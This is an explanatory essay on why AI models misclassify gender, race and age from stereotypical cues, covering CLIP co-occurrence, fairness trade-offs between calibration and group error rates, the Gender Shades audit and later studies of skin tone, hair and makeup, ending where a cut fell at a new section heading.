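# Stereotypical cues in web data and the errors AI models make when they infer gender, race and age

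## How a model guesses gender, race or age, and why the guess can fail

Many artificial intelligence systems assign people a gender, race or age. These labels are *inferred attributes* when the person has not stated them or has stated something different. Face-analysis services label a portrait "male" or "female". Translation programs have to pick "he" or "she" when the source language does not specify gender, and chatbots may tailor an answer to the kind of person who seems to be asking. Some inferred attributes appear in the output as a word or pronoun, while others stay inside the model, where researchers look for them with simple classifiers called linear probes.

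A *cue* is any feature of the input that a model uses as evidence for a demographic attribute, such as hair length, a first name, an occupation, a hobby or the room in the background. A cue is *stereotypical* when people or training data link it to a group even though many members of the group lack it and many people outside the group have it. Long hair, for example, is a stereotypical cue for women. A man with long hair is a *counter-stereotypical person*, someone whose cues point to a group other than their own, and a model that relies on hair length will tend to misclassify him. Such people are more common in some groups than in others, so the *group error rate*, the share of a group's members whose attribute the model gets wrong, can be low for one group and very high for another even when overall accuracy looks fine.

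### From co-occurrence to association

CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021 and that many later systems build on, was trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures with their captions. One part of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another part turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both parts so that a picture's numbers match those of its own caption more closely than those of other captions in the same batch. To guess the gender of a person in a picture, a user can compare the picture with two captions, "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and choose the closer match.

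This procedure doesn't mark which part of the picture the word "woman" refers to. Web captions describe a whole image, not the individuals in it (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*). If captions on kitchen pictures often mention women, the model learns to associate "woman" with the stove and the tiles as well as the face.

Two things *co-occur* when they appear together in the data. A common measure of how strongly they do so, pointwise mutual information, corrects for how common each one is alone. It is the logarithm of p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)), the rate at which two words appear together divided by the rate expected by chance. If "woman" is in 5 per cent of captions and "kitchen" in 1 per cent, both would appear in 0.05 per cent by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.08 per cent, the ratio is 1.6 and its natural logarithm is about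 0.47. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, computed this measure for pairs drawn from 21,718 caption words. They then generated 200,000 test images, each pairing a target object with something else, and asked CLIP to name the target. Accuracy rose with the pair's co-occurrence (a correlation of 0.97), and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5 per cent of pairs than for the bottom 5 per cent. The gap was only slightly smaller in the largest model (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8). LLaVA, a question-answering model built on CLIP, also tends to answer "Yes" when a question names things that often appear together, whether or not "Yes" is correct. These tests used objects, not people's genders, but the training procedure does not treat people separately.

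Language models pick up the same kind of link from text alone. They learn to predict the next word, so if "she" follows sentences about a job more often than "he" does, they lower their average prediction error by giving "she" a higher probability.

Standard training looks for the model with the smallest error averaged over all examples. It supplies inputs and correct answers but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the resulting problem, uses the example of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can score well by relying on the background, but it then fails on a landbird beside a lake. Models are especially prone to this when the background is easier to learn or less noisy than the bird. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious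 Correlations* (2025) describes the same problem with cows, which usually appear on grass, and camels, which usually appear on sand. Average accuracy stays good, but the errors are concentrated in images of cows on sand.

The comparison with birds is limited because a photograph of a waterbird contains the bird itself, but nothing in a photograph of a person settles their gender. The photograph may show a jaw, a haircut, makeup or a kitchen, which all correlate with gender to some degree. Even a better-trained model would therefore have no clean set of proper features to rely on, only cues whose reliability varies from one cue to another and from person to person.

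### A thousand kitchen photographs

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 photographs of people in kitchens, 800 of them women and 200 men, with faces too blurred to read. It minimises its average error by answering "woman" every time. That answer is right for 80 per cent of the photographs, but the error rate is 0 per cent for women and 100 per cent for men. Answering "woman" at random four times in five would match the proportions in the data, but would be right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

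Now let the pictures sharpen a little, so that one facial feature becomes visible, say a heavy jaw. Three quarters of the men have it and one quarter of the women do. Seeing it favours "man" by 3 to 1. Bayes' rule says how to combine this with what the kitchen already suggests:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

Before the model uses the face, the odds are 4 to 1 for "woman". A heavy jaw favours "man" by 3 to 1, which leaves odds of 4 to 3 for "woman", a probability of about 57 per cent. The counts match, since 200 women and 150 men in the photographs have a heavy jaw. Even when it detects and weights the facial evidence correctly, the model labels all 200 men in the photographs as women, whether or not they have a heavy jaw. A man in this kitchen gets the right label only if the facial evidence for "man" is stronger than 4 to 1, while a woman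 still gets the right label when that evidence is almost as strong.

A model could ignore the kitchen and use only the jaw. It would then misclassify the same share of men and women, 25 per cent. The men's error rate has dropped from 100 per cent, but total errors have risen from 200 to 250 because there are four times as many women as men. Training to minimise average error will not produce this rule unless someone changes the objective.

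If the model is then used in a place where half the cooks are men, it still applies the 4-to-1 odds it learned.

| Kitchen and rule | Women mislabelled | Men mislabelled | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kitchen, room and jaw | 0 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 80% |
| Original kitchen, jaw only | 200 of 800 | 50 of 200 | 75% |
| New kitchen, room and jaw with the old odds | 0 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 50% |
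| New kitchen, jaw only | 125 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 75% |

Accuracy falls to 50 per cent because men now make up a larger share of the test set. The model still classifies every woman correctly and every man incorrectly, as it did before. A high accuracy figure from a test set with few counter-stereotypical people is therefore very weak evidence of how the model treats them.

The kitchen example shows four things that arguments about biased models often confuse. The first is a true statistical association, since 80 per cent of the people in the photographs are women. The second is an exaggerated association, since the model answers "woman" 100 per cent of the time. Researchers have also measured this effect in real systems. The third is error about individuals. Each man labelled "woman" is an error, even though the statistic behind the label is accurate. The fourth is unequal error between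 groups, since all 200 errors fall on men. Some of these can occur without the others. A model that tossed a coin for each photograph would make about 500 individual errors but treat the two groups alike. A model that answered "woman" at random 80 per cent of the time would not exaggerate the association, but it would still mislabel 80 per cent of the men and only 20 per cent of the women.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that hold in the world from those created by how the data was sampled. Pictures of cooking may show mostly women because women do most of the cooking where the pictures came from, or because photographers and websites prefer to show women cooking. Text has the same problem. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted gendered words in sentences that mention 220 occupations in Dolma, the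 open text collection behind the OLMo language models. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words, which underrepresents women relative to actual employment figures. The model trained on that text reproduced the skew and slightly increased it.

### The default group

When the input contains little or no evidence about the person, the model relies on the starting odds and answers with whichever group they favour, its *default group*. The default group depends on the setting, so it is "woman" in the kitchen above and very likely "man" in a car workshop.

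CLIP shows something close to a general default. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) gave it photographs of people who had stated their own pronouns, along with a set of gender-related descriptions to choose from. CLIP chose the neutral label "unspecified" at a rate of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues interpret this as CLIP treating men as the default people. Strictly, the result shows that CLIP is more likely to leave gender out when it describes a man, which is not quite the same as answering "man" when evidence is missing.

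A model's default does not simply copy its training data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the language model OLMo 3 write short stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not state. Except in heavily male jobs, the model made the workers women more often than US labour figures would predict. Each training stage after the initial one made female characters more likely, until their odds were 3.14 times those in the base model. Yet the text used for the first of these stages contains only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, and most of the occupations tested lean male in it. Gadhia and colleagues did not audit the data for the later stages, which may explain part of the shift, but the jump after the first stage remains unexplained.

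### Calibrated probabilities, unequal errors

A model that reports accurate probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can still be unfair once someone turns those probabilities into labels. Probabilities are accurate in this sense, or *calibrated*, if they match the actual proportions, so that 57 per cent of the people given a 57 per cent chance of being a woman are women. The kitchen model that uses both room and jaw is calibrated. It gives 57 per cent to the 350 people with a heavy jaw, of whom 200 are women, and 92 per cent to the other 650, of whom 600 are women. Both probabilities are above 50 per cent, so using that mark as the cutoff labels every man a woman.

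The model is also no longer calibrated in the new kitchen. Only 25 per cent of the people there with a heavy jaw are women, but the model still estimates 57 per cent.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. They considered three conditions on a score. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, people with a score of z have a probability z of having the property. Balance for the positive class requires that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who lack it. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or if the *base rate*, the share of people with the property, is the same in both groups. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires data that come close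 to one of these two cases.

In the case of gender, the property is "is a woman" and the two groups are people in kitchens and people in workshops. Suppose a workshop has 800 men and 200 women, with jaws distributed as before. A calibrated model gives women in the kitchen an average score of 0.84 and women in the workshop an average of 0.34. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies every woman in the workshop as a man. By the theorem, no calibrated score can close such gaps for both men and women if prediction is imperfect and the two places have different shares of women.

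Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a matching result for yes-or-no answers. Let p be the share of women in a place, PPV the share of "woman" answers that are right, FNR the share of women the model misses, and FPR the share of men it calls women. For any classifier,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model labels people as women or men in two places. In both, 80 per cent of the people it labels "woman" are women, and it misses 20 per cent of the women. If women are half the people in the first place and 30 per cent in the second, the model must mislabel 20 per cent of the men in the first and 8.6 per cent in the second.

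Both proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of being arrested again. Critics showed that its errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, and defenders replied that its scores were calibrated. Both were right, so the dispute continued. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophy paper, argues against treating equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the choice of measure depends on how the score is used, with calibration mattering most to a physician who reads a score and sets a single threshold, and equal false-positive rates mattering most to people whom a court may detain.

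On that reasoning, group error rates should carry more weight than calibration when a system attaches a gender to someone. It doesn't help the man in the kitchen that 57 per cent of the people who resemble him are women. Calibration does have one practical use here, in deciding when the system should withhold a label. If the kitchen model labels people only when its confidence is above 90 per cent, it mislabels 50 men instead of 200 and leaves 350 people unlabelled, but it still never labels anyone "man".

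### What counts as the right answer

Every error rate so far was based on the assumption that someone knows who the men and women are. In a real test, the label treated as correct comes from an onlooker, the person themselves, or a record, and these sources disagree.

A *perceived attribute* is the label a stranger would give a person, as opposed to the one the person would give themselves. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) had to make this distinction explicit in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* because their test faces were synthetic and didn't belong to real people. "Gender" in their study means the algorithm's prediction of what a casual observer would report, in the way that visitors call Michelangelo's *David* male. Perceived labels suit some questions well, such as whether employers or landlords discriminate on appearance, because the answer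 depends on what the employer or landlord sees.

Such labels are uncertain even as a record of appearance. Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier of perceived race and compared it with two human annotators, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The classifier agreed with the humans at 0.638, and the humans agreed with each other at 0.654. A label that counts as an error against one annotator often matches the other's judgment. Their gender classifier never confused men with women in this check, but it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the humans had written "unclear". Labels inferred this way bring stereotypical cues into the reference data used to check models' guesses.

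Checking guesses against self-reported gender changes measured accuracy most for transgender and non-binary people. For *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) collected 2,450 Instagram portraits, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that users had put on their own posts. They tested the face services of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on these portraits. On average, the services were right for 98.3 per cent of the pictures tagged as women, 97.6 per cent of those tagged as men, 87.3 per cent of those tagged as trans women and 70.5 per cent of those tagged as trans men. Accuracy was zero for the three non-binary hashtags because the services could return only "male" or "female".

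With each hashtag weighted equally, those services were about 98 per cent accurate on the "man" and "woman" tags, 88 per cent when the tags for trans men and trans women were included, and 51 per cent across all seven. No real population has that mix, but the services were the same each time, so the figures differ only because of which tags were included. If onlookers had supplied the labels, any trans man whom both the onlooker and the service took for a woman would have been counted as a correct answer, even though the service had got his gender wrong.

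Adding a third gender label does not solve this, because a person's appearance may not show their gender. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer science faculty, labelled scholars by first name and used human coders where the name was unclear. Among 811 people who had stated their gender in a survey, the procedure misclassified no women, two men, and all 15 non-binary people. The coders could choose a non-binary label, but would have applied it to only three of the 15.

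Researchers can ask people to describe themselves instead of guessing, but this is expensive. Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 collecting images from consenting people who described themselves, plus about $450,000 in fixed costs, for a final set of 10,318 images. They asked for pronouns rather than gender identity, which is more private. The expense partly explains why so many test sets rely on guesses.

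Records are usually more reliable than either for age, because they include a date of birth, but for race their reliability depends on who filled in the form. Until 2003, clerks and clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs recorded patients' race by looking at them. After that, the department began asking patients. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* (Sohn, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) compared the two kinds of record for 966,152 people and found that they matched in 95.1 per cent of cases, but the rate varied widely by group. The old record matched the patient's own answer for 97.6 per cent of white patients and 94.0 per cent of African Americans, but for only 35.3 per cent of Asians and Pacific Islanders and 31.8 per cent of American Indians and Alaska Natives. Staff had recorded 58 per cent of that last group as white, the majority label, much as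 the kitchen model falls back on "woman". *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, a review, reports a similar split in a national health survey, with 98 per cent agreement for white participants and 35 per cent for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. A model that reproduced the veterans' old records perfectly would score 100 per cent against them, but by the patients' own account it would be wrong about 68 per cent of the American Indians and Alaska Natives.

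## Gender classifiers for faces and the dispute over skin tone, hair and makeup

A gender classifier for faces finds the face in a photograph and labels it "male" or "female", sometimes with a confidence score. Several large technology companies have sold one as part of an image analysis package. In 2018 an audit showed that three of these products mislabelled darker-skinned women far more often than any other group. Researchers have since disagreed about whether skin tone, hair length, makeup or face shape is responsible.

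### The Gender Shades audit

MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* audit began when Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, ran her TED speaker portrait through several companies' face-analysis tools. According to the project page, some tools found no face in the photo and others labelled it male.

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people (about 80 per cent in one and 86 per cent in another), so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The gender labels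 came from names, titles and appearance, so they record perceived gender.

| Service, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's error rate of 34.7 per cent means that the service labelled about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women as men. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the test set but at least 61 per cent of each service's errors. A company quoting only its overall accuracy could still have claimed 88 to 94 per cent.

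Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of "female" labels that were wrong. But they also report that Microsoft's classifier mislabelled no men in South Africa, where its error rate for darker women was 23.8 per cent. If no men were mislabelled, no "female" labels were wrong, so the reported figures must be ordinary group error rates, meaning the share of each group that was mislabelled.

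Photo quality is unlikely to be the main cause of the higher error rates for darker women. The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, but the South African portraits were good and covered a wide range of skin types. On those portraits alone, the three classifiers' error rates for darker women were 23.8, 36.0 and 33.1 per cent, and no other group's rate exceeded 5.7 per cent. The comparison with lighter women is weak, though, because the South African set has only about 27 of them.

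Ancestry is harder to rule out. In this test set, 86 per cent of the African politicians had darker skin, against 3 per cent of the Europeans. Skin tone therefore correlates with anything else that differs between politicians in Senegal and Sweden, such as hairstyle, makeup, jewellery or face shape. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that darker skin might go together with facial geometries or "gender display norms" that were rare in the training data.

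### What the companies changed

The three companies received the results in December 2017, before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about half a year. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker women had dropped from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent at Face++ and from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent at IBM. They also tested two companies that the original audit had left out. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent, and neither made any errors on lighter men. Being named in public seems to have pushed companies to act, though nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may also have improved without being named.

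IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker women on its own replica of the test, much lower than the auditors' figure. IBM counted only the answers its classifier gave with more than 99 per cent confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

Buolamwini argued that these improvements debunk the idea that the problem is mainly physics, as reported in Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. Microsoft's result supports her, because new software could not have cut the error rate to 1.5 per cent on the same portraits if cameras had captured too little detail in dark skin. The improvement doesn't show which cue the old versions had misused, though, because the companies credited more diverse data without publishing what they had added. Part of the gain may also be specific to parliamentary portraits, since the audit contained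 enough detail for others to rebuild the test set.

In June 2020, during the protests over racial equity in the United States, IBM shut down its facial recognition service and left the market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its own until a federal law regulated the technology. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) still lists Amazon Rekognition and Face++ among the commercially available tools that offer gender classification.

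### Changing the skin tone in real photographs

The most direct way to find out whether skin tone matters is to change it and leave everything else alone. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, did this with 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. They tested IBM's service in August 2018, after the update, when it mislabelled 17.5 per cent of dark-skinned women, about half the rate in the original audit. Their study therefore covers the errors that remained after the update and can't show what caused the ones the update fixed.

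The researchers described each pixel by its brightness and two colour values. The colour values of skin pixels hardly differed between dark-skinned and light-skinned people, so the researchers changed only the brightness. One method raised or lowered the brightness of every skin pixel in a portrait by the same amount, which is fast but looks artificial. The other, optimal transport, gave the skin the same distribution of brightness as another person's while altering the picture as little as possible, which looks more natural.

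IBM's service returns a score from 0 for female to 1 for male. Among dark-skinned women, 86.6 per cent of scores changed by no more than 0.1 after the simple shift, and 76.6 per cent did after the more natural method. The scores of light-skinned women barely changed when the researchers darkened their skin. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

The evidence is strong for half of that conclusion, that dark skin alone does not make this classifier label a woman as a man. Darkening the skin in images of 296 light-skinned women produced no new errors with one method and two with the other.

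The other half is less secure. The more natural method of lightening corrected the label of 9 of the 212 dark-skinned women. That is 4 per cent of the women, but about a quarter of the 33 the service had originally mislabelled. The simple shift corrected five. The paper doesn't report how many women went from a right label to a wrong one, so the net gain may be smaller. A threshold of 0.1 can also hide a real change when most scores lie close to 0 or 1. For example, a drop from 0.99 to 0.95 is below the threshold but cuts the odds for "male" from 99 to 1 down to 19 to 1. Skin tone seems to be a minor but probably not negligible cause of the errors.

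### How much of the gap comes from hair length

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that 29 of the 33 mislabelled dark-skinned women had short hair. Chance alone would account for about 24 of these, because 72 per cent of all the dark-skinned women in the set had short hair. The researchers then sorted all the women by hair length to investigate further.

| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
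|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Short hair lowers accuracy in both groups, and it is more common among the dark-skinned women. How much of the gap between the groups comes from this difference in hair? A group's overall accuracy is the average of its two accuracies, weighted by how many women have each hair length:

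dark-skinned women: 0.72 × 75 + 0.28 × 92 = 79.8 per cent

light-skinned women: 0.46 × 90 + 0.54 × 99.5 = 95.1 per cent

Now give the dark-skinned women the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women, and leave the accuracies as they are:

0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92 = 84.2 per cent

The change closes 4.4 points, or 29 per cent, of the roughly 15.4-point gap. The reverse calculation, which gives light-skinned women the hair lengths of dark-skinned women, lowers their accuracy by 2.5 points, or only 16 per cent of the gap. Most of the gap remains among women with the same hair length. Among long-haired women, the service mislabelled 8 per cent of those with dark skin and 0.5 per cent of those with light skin.

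However, the published numbers are not quite consistent. Muthukumar and colleagues give the overall accuracy of IBM's service as 82.5 per cent for dark-skinned women and 98.5 per cent for light-skinned women, not 79.8 and 95.1, and they don't explain the difference. If the four accuracies in the table are right, the higher totals imply that only about 56 per cent of the dark-skinned women and 11 per cent of the light-skinned women had short hair. The lower shares have some support from Balakrishnan and colleagues, who put together their own copy of the portraits and wrote that almost no light-skinned women in the set have short hair. With the lower shares, differences in hair length would explain 7.7 points of the 16-point gap, or nearly half, instead of under a third. The two teams may have defined short hair differently. Either way, at least half of the gap remains after matching women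 on hair length.

### What cropping and makeup can show

Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the portraits to the face, removing the hair, and classified them with two systems trained on cropped faces. One system was 66.3 per cent accurate for dark-skinned women and 80.6 per cent for light-skinned women. For the other, the figures were about 80 per cent and above 95 per cent. Because the gap persisted, they concluded that hair does not explain it.

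The test shows that a classifier can perform unequally on the two groups even when the images show no hair. The researchers could not get IBM's service to accept such tight crops, so they trained and tested replacements. The result therefore doesn't show that IBM's service ignores hair. A classifier trained on images without hair will rely more on the rest of the face, and its errors may have other causes.

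Cropping also doesn't remove all the effects of hair. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, measured how much hair remains in the standard crops for face recognition, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. For white women, hair commonly filled 40 to 50 per cent of the cropped image. The IBM study used tighter crops, but long hair also hides the ears and the sides of the face, which cropping can't reveal.

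If hair and skin tone don't explain most of the gap, something else in the face must. To find it, Muthukumar and colleagues trained another network on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and searched each portrait for the smallest part that alone produced the network's answer. This was mostly the lips (often red or pink), eyes and cheeks for faces classified as female, and the nose and forehead for those classified as male. They suggested that the network had learned to associate women with the makeup celebrities wear for photographs, and that it generalised poorly to African women because lips and cheekbones differ on average between populations.

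This is plausible, but it is the least tested part of their argument. They did not add or remove makeup to see whether the label changed, or compare African and European women with similar features. The network was also much less accurate than IBM's, with 70.5 per cent accuracy for dark-skinned women. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) cites earlier work with a related explanation, which attributed Black women's high error rate to a facial similarity with Black men. That can't be the full explanation either, since Microsoft's updated classifier told the two groups apart almost perfectly on the parliament portraits.

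### A thousand matched sets of synthetic faces

Hair is difficult to change convincingly in a real photograph, so Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces instead. An image generator turns a long list of random numbers into a picture of a face. The researchers had people rate 5,000 generated faces for gender, skin tone, hair length and other features, and used the ratings to work out how to change the numbers to make hair longer or skin darker. A change meant to shorten the hair also made faces look more masculine, so they removed the part of each adjustment that affected the other features.

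They then produced 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these faces too, and the researchers dropped any that looked fake, ambiguous or under age, leaving 5,335. They tested two classifiers of their own, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be balanced by race, gender and age. Both did worst on dark-skinned women in the parliament portraits, as the commercial services had.

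On the synthetic faces that pattern disappeared. Both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, but at a given hair length skin tone had no consistent effect. To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of an error as a sum of separate contributions:

log odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the face has a certain feature, such as a beard or dark skin, and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is the effect of that feature when the others stay the same. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had sizeable effects, while skin tone had a negligible one. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the parliament portraits had made a bias about hair look like a bias about dark-skinned women.

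The researchers found that their regression left out earrings, which nobody had rated. The generator tended to add them when it made a dark-skinned face look more female. A classifier that treats earrings as a sign of a woman would then do unusually well on dark-skinned women, which could cancel out a real disadvantage from skin tone. The generator also tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair. That probably explains why long hair didn't seem to increase errors on men, and it means the experiment provides little evidence about long-haired men without beards.

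A deeper problem is that the generator learned from Flickr photographs and, without steering, mostly produced white-looking faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues could steer it towards darker skin, but they note that such generators struggle with faces unlike the ones they learned from. If its dark-skinned faces kept mostly European features, the test could find that skin tone has little effect and still miss a classifier that fails on African facial features. The brightness experiment with real portraits has the same limitation, because it also left the shape of the face unchanged. Both studies found that skin tone matters little, but neither tested the explanation that Muthukumar and colleagues favoured.

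Both teams worked for companies with something at stake. The IBM study came from IBM Research and examined IBM's own product. Everyone on the synthetic-face study had a position at Amazon Web Services, whose parent company had just done badly in the follow-up audit. A finding that skin tone is not the cause is convenient for a company accused of racial bias. But the IBM researchers published an error rate for their employer's product that was about five times the company's own figure, and both teams described their methods in enough detail for others to repeat. The original audit had a similar tie, since Gebru worked at Microsoft Research and Microsoft's service came out best. These ties are a good reason to want independent replications, but they don't justify dismissing any of the results.

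### Why the cause matters for repairs and less for harm

A dark-skinned woman whom a classifier labels male gets the same wrong label whether her skin, her hair or her lack of lipstick caused the error. Even if a classifier relies on hair rather than race, a rule that short hair means "man" will produce errors mostly for groups whose women often wear their hair short. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) adds that misgendering by a machine may come across as a greater insult because people see computers as objective.

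The cause of the errors matters to engineers deciding which photographs to collect. The audit's results suggest adding more dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of every race, along with more children, teenagers and possibly older people. Muthukumar and colleagues want training data that also varies by profession, culture and income, so that fewer of the people in it look like celebrities.

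The IBM study's hair figures allow a rough comparison of the two main proposals, on the optimistic assumption that each works perfectly. The hair remedy would make classifiers as accurate on short-haired women as on long-haired women with the same skin tone, while the skin-tone remedy would make them as accurate on dark-skinned women as on light-skinned women with the same hair length.

| Scenario | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
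|---|---|---|
| As published | 79.8% | 95.1% |
| Hair remedy works perfectly | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| Skin-tone remedy works perfectly | 92.7% | 95.1% |

Dark-skinned women gain almost as much from the skin-tone remedy as from the hair remedy. The hair remedy also helps light-skinned women, so it leaves a wider gap between the two groups, 7.5 points compared with about 2.5. Judging only by the gap would therefore favor the skin-tone remedy, even though the hair remedy prevents more errors. A company could also use both.

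Balancing the training data may not be enough to remove these errors. The FairFace classifier in the synthetic-face study was trained on a balanced collection but still did worst on dark-skinned women in the parliament portraits. For face recognition, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* that training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. Comparing photographs with equal amounts of visible face, however, removed most of women's disadvantage in matching two pictures of the same person. Long hair hurts recognition because it covers the face, whereas short hair hurts women in gender classification because the classifier treats it as evidence for "man".

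Other remedies change the training method, but many of them need demographic labels for every training photograph or improve fairness while lowering overall accuracy. Krishnan avoids the labels by training a classifier on faces together with written descriptions. Some of the descriptions are deliberately wrong, and one part of the system is trained to detect whether a description matches the face, which pushes the classifier to learn finer details. After training, the classifier needs only the photograph. Krishnan reports smaller differences between groups and higher accuracy than earlier methods.

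### Transgender and non-binary people

None of these remedies was designed for people whose gender differs from what an onlooker would assume. Among the men and women in the Instagram test by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, the commercial services were least accurate on trans men, classifying about 71 per cent correctly.

The low figure for trans men is surprising because the services in the parliament audit mostly erred by labelling women as men, which might lead one to expect them to label trans men "male" fairly readily. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) suggests that the training data contain a narrower range of men than of women, so the services don't label people outside that range "male". In the tests on synthetic faces, the classifier trained on celebrities often labelled baby boys and other young boys as female, and facial hair strongly affected errors. A young trans man with a smooth face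 may be labelled female for the same reason, though this is an inference from tests on other kinds of faces.

If a classifier relies on hair to infer gender, training it to give hair less weight would reduce its errors on short-haired women. But the change might increase its errors on trans men with short hair, whom the classifier may have labeled "male" partly because of their hair.

The cues are also easy to manipulate. *My Kind of Woman* recounts how the transgender artist Ada Ada Ada tested gender classifiers in 2021 on photographs of the artist's own body and found several ways to change their output. A person's gender does not change between two such photographs, so a classifier whose output changes is responding to presentation.

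A classifier that can only answer "male" or "female" will misclassify non-binary people however good its training data is. Research has been slow to move beyond these two categories. Krishnan, for example, kept them so that the results would be comparable with earlier work. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) criticises technical fixes for leaving out the person's relationship with the system, even though gender is a matter of self-identification.

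### A 2026 retest with generated faces

The old pattern persists in software that anyone can download. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 26,400 faces of Asian, Black and white men and women. Some prompts named only race and gender, and others added a word such as "happy", "unhappy" or "intelligent". They cropped the pictures to the face and ran three open classifiers on them: InsightFace, DeepFace and the FairFace collection's own classifier.

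With the plain prompts, InsightFace correctly labelled 39.5 per cent of the Black women from the older generator and 58.5 per cent of those from the newer one. DeepFace correctly labelled 32.5 and 58.5 per cent. The FairFace classifier correctly labelled at least 95.5 per cent of the women of each race.

Including the word "unhappy" in the prompt could make the results much worse. DeepFace labelled only 11.3 per cent of "unhappy" women from the older generator as female, and 9.7 per cent of those from the newer one. InsightFace labelled 28.5 and 12.3 per cent as female. Unhappy women in the newer generator's pictures were older, less groomed and without makeup, which fits the idea that classifiers rely on makeup. But the older generator's pictures showed unhappiness mainly through frowns and downturned mouths, and DeepFace did almost as badly on those. Expression therefore seems to matter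 as well, but the experiment can't separate the effects of expression, age and makeup because the prompts changed all three together.

Doh and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt, without asking people whether the face looked like a woman's, so some of the pictures may have been ambiguous. Ambiguity can't account for most of the failures, because the FairFace classifier correctly labelled about nine in ten of the same "unhappy" women.

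## Gender guessed from the scene around a person

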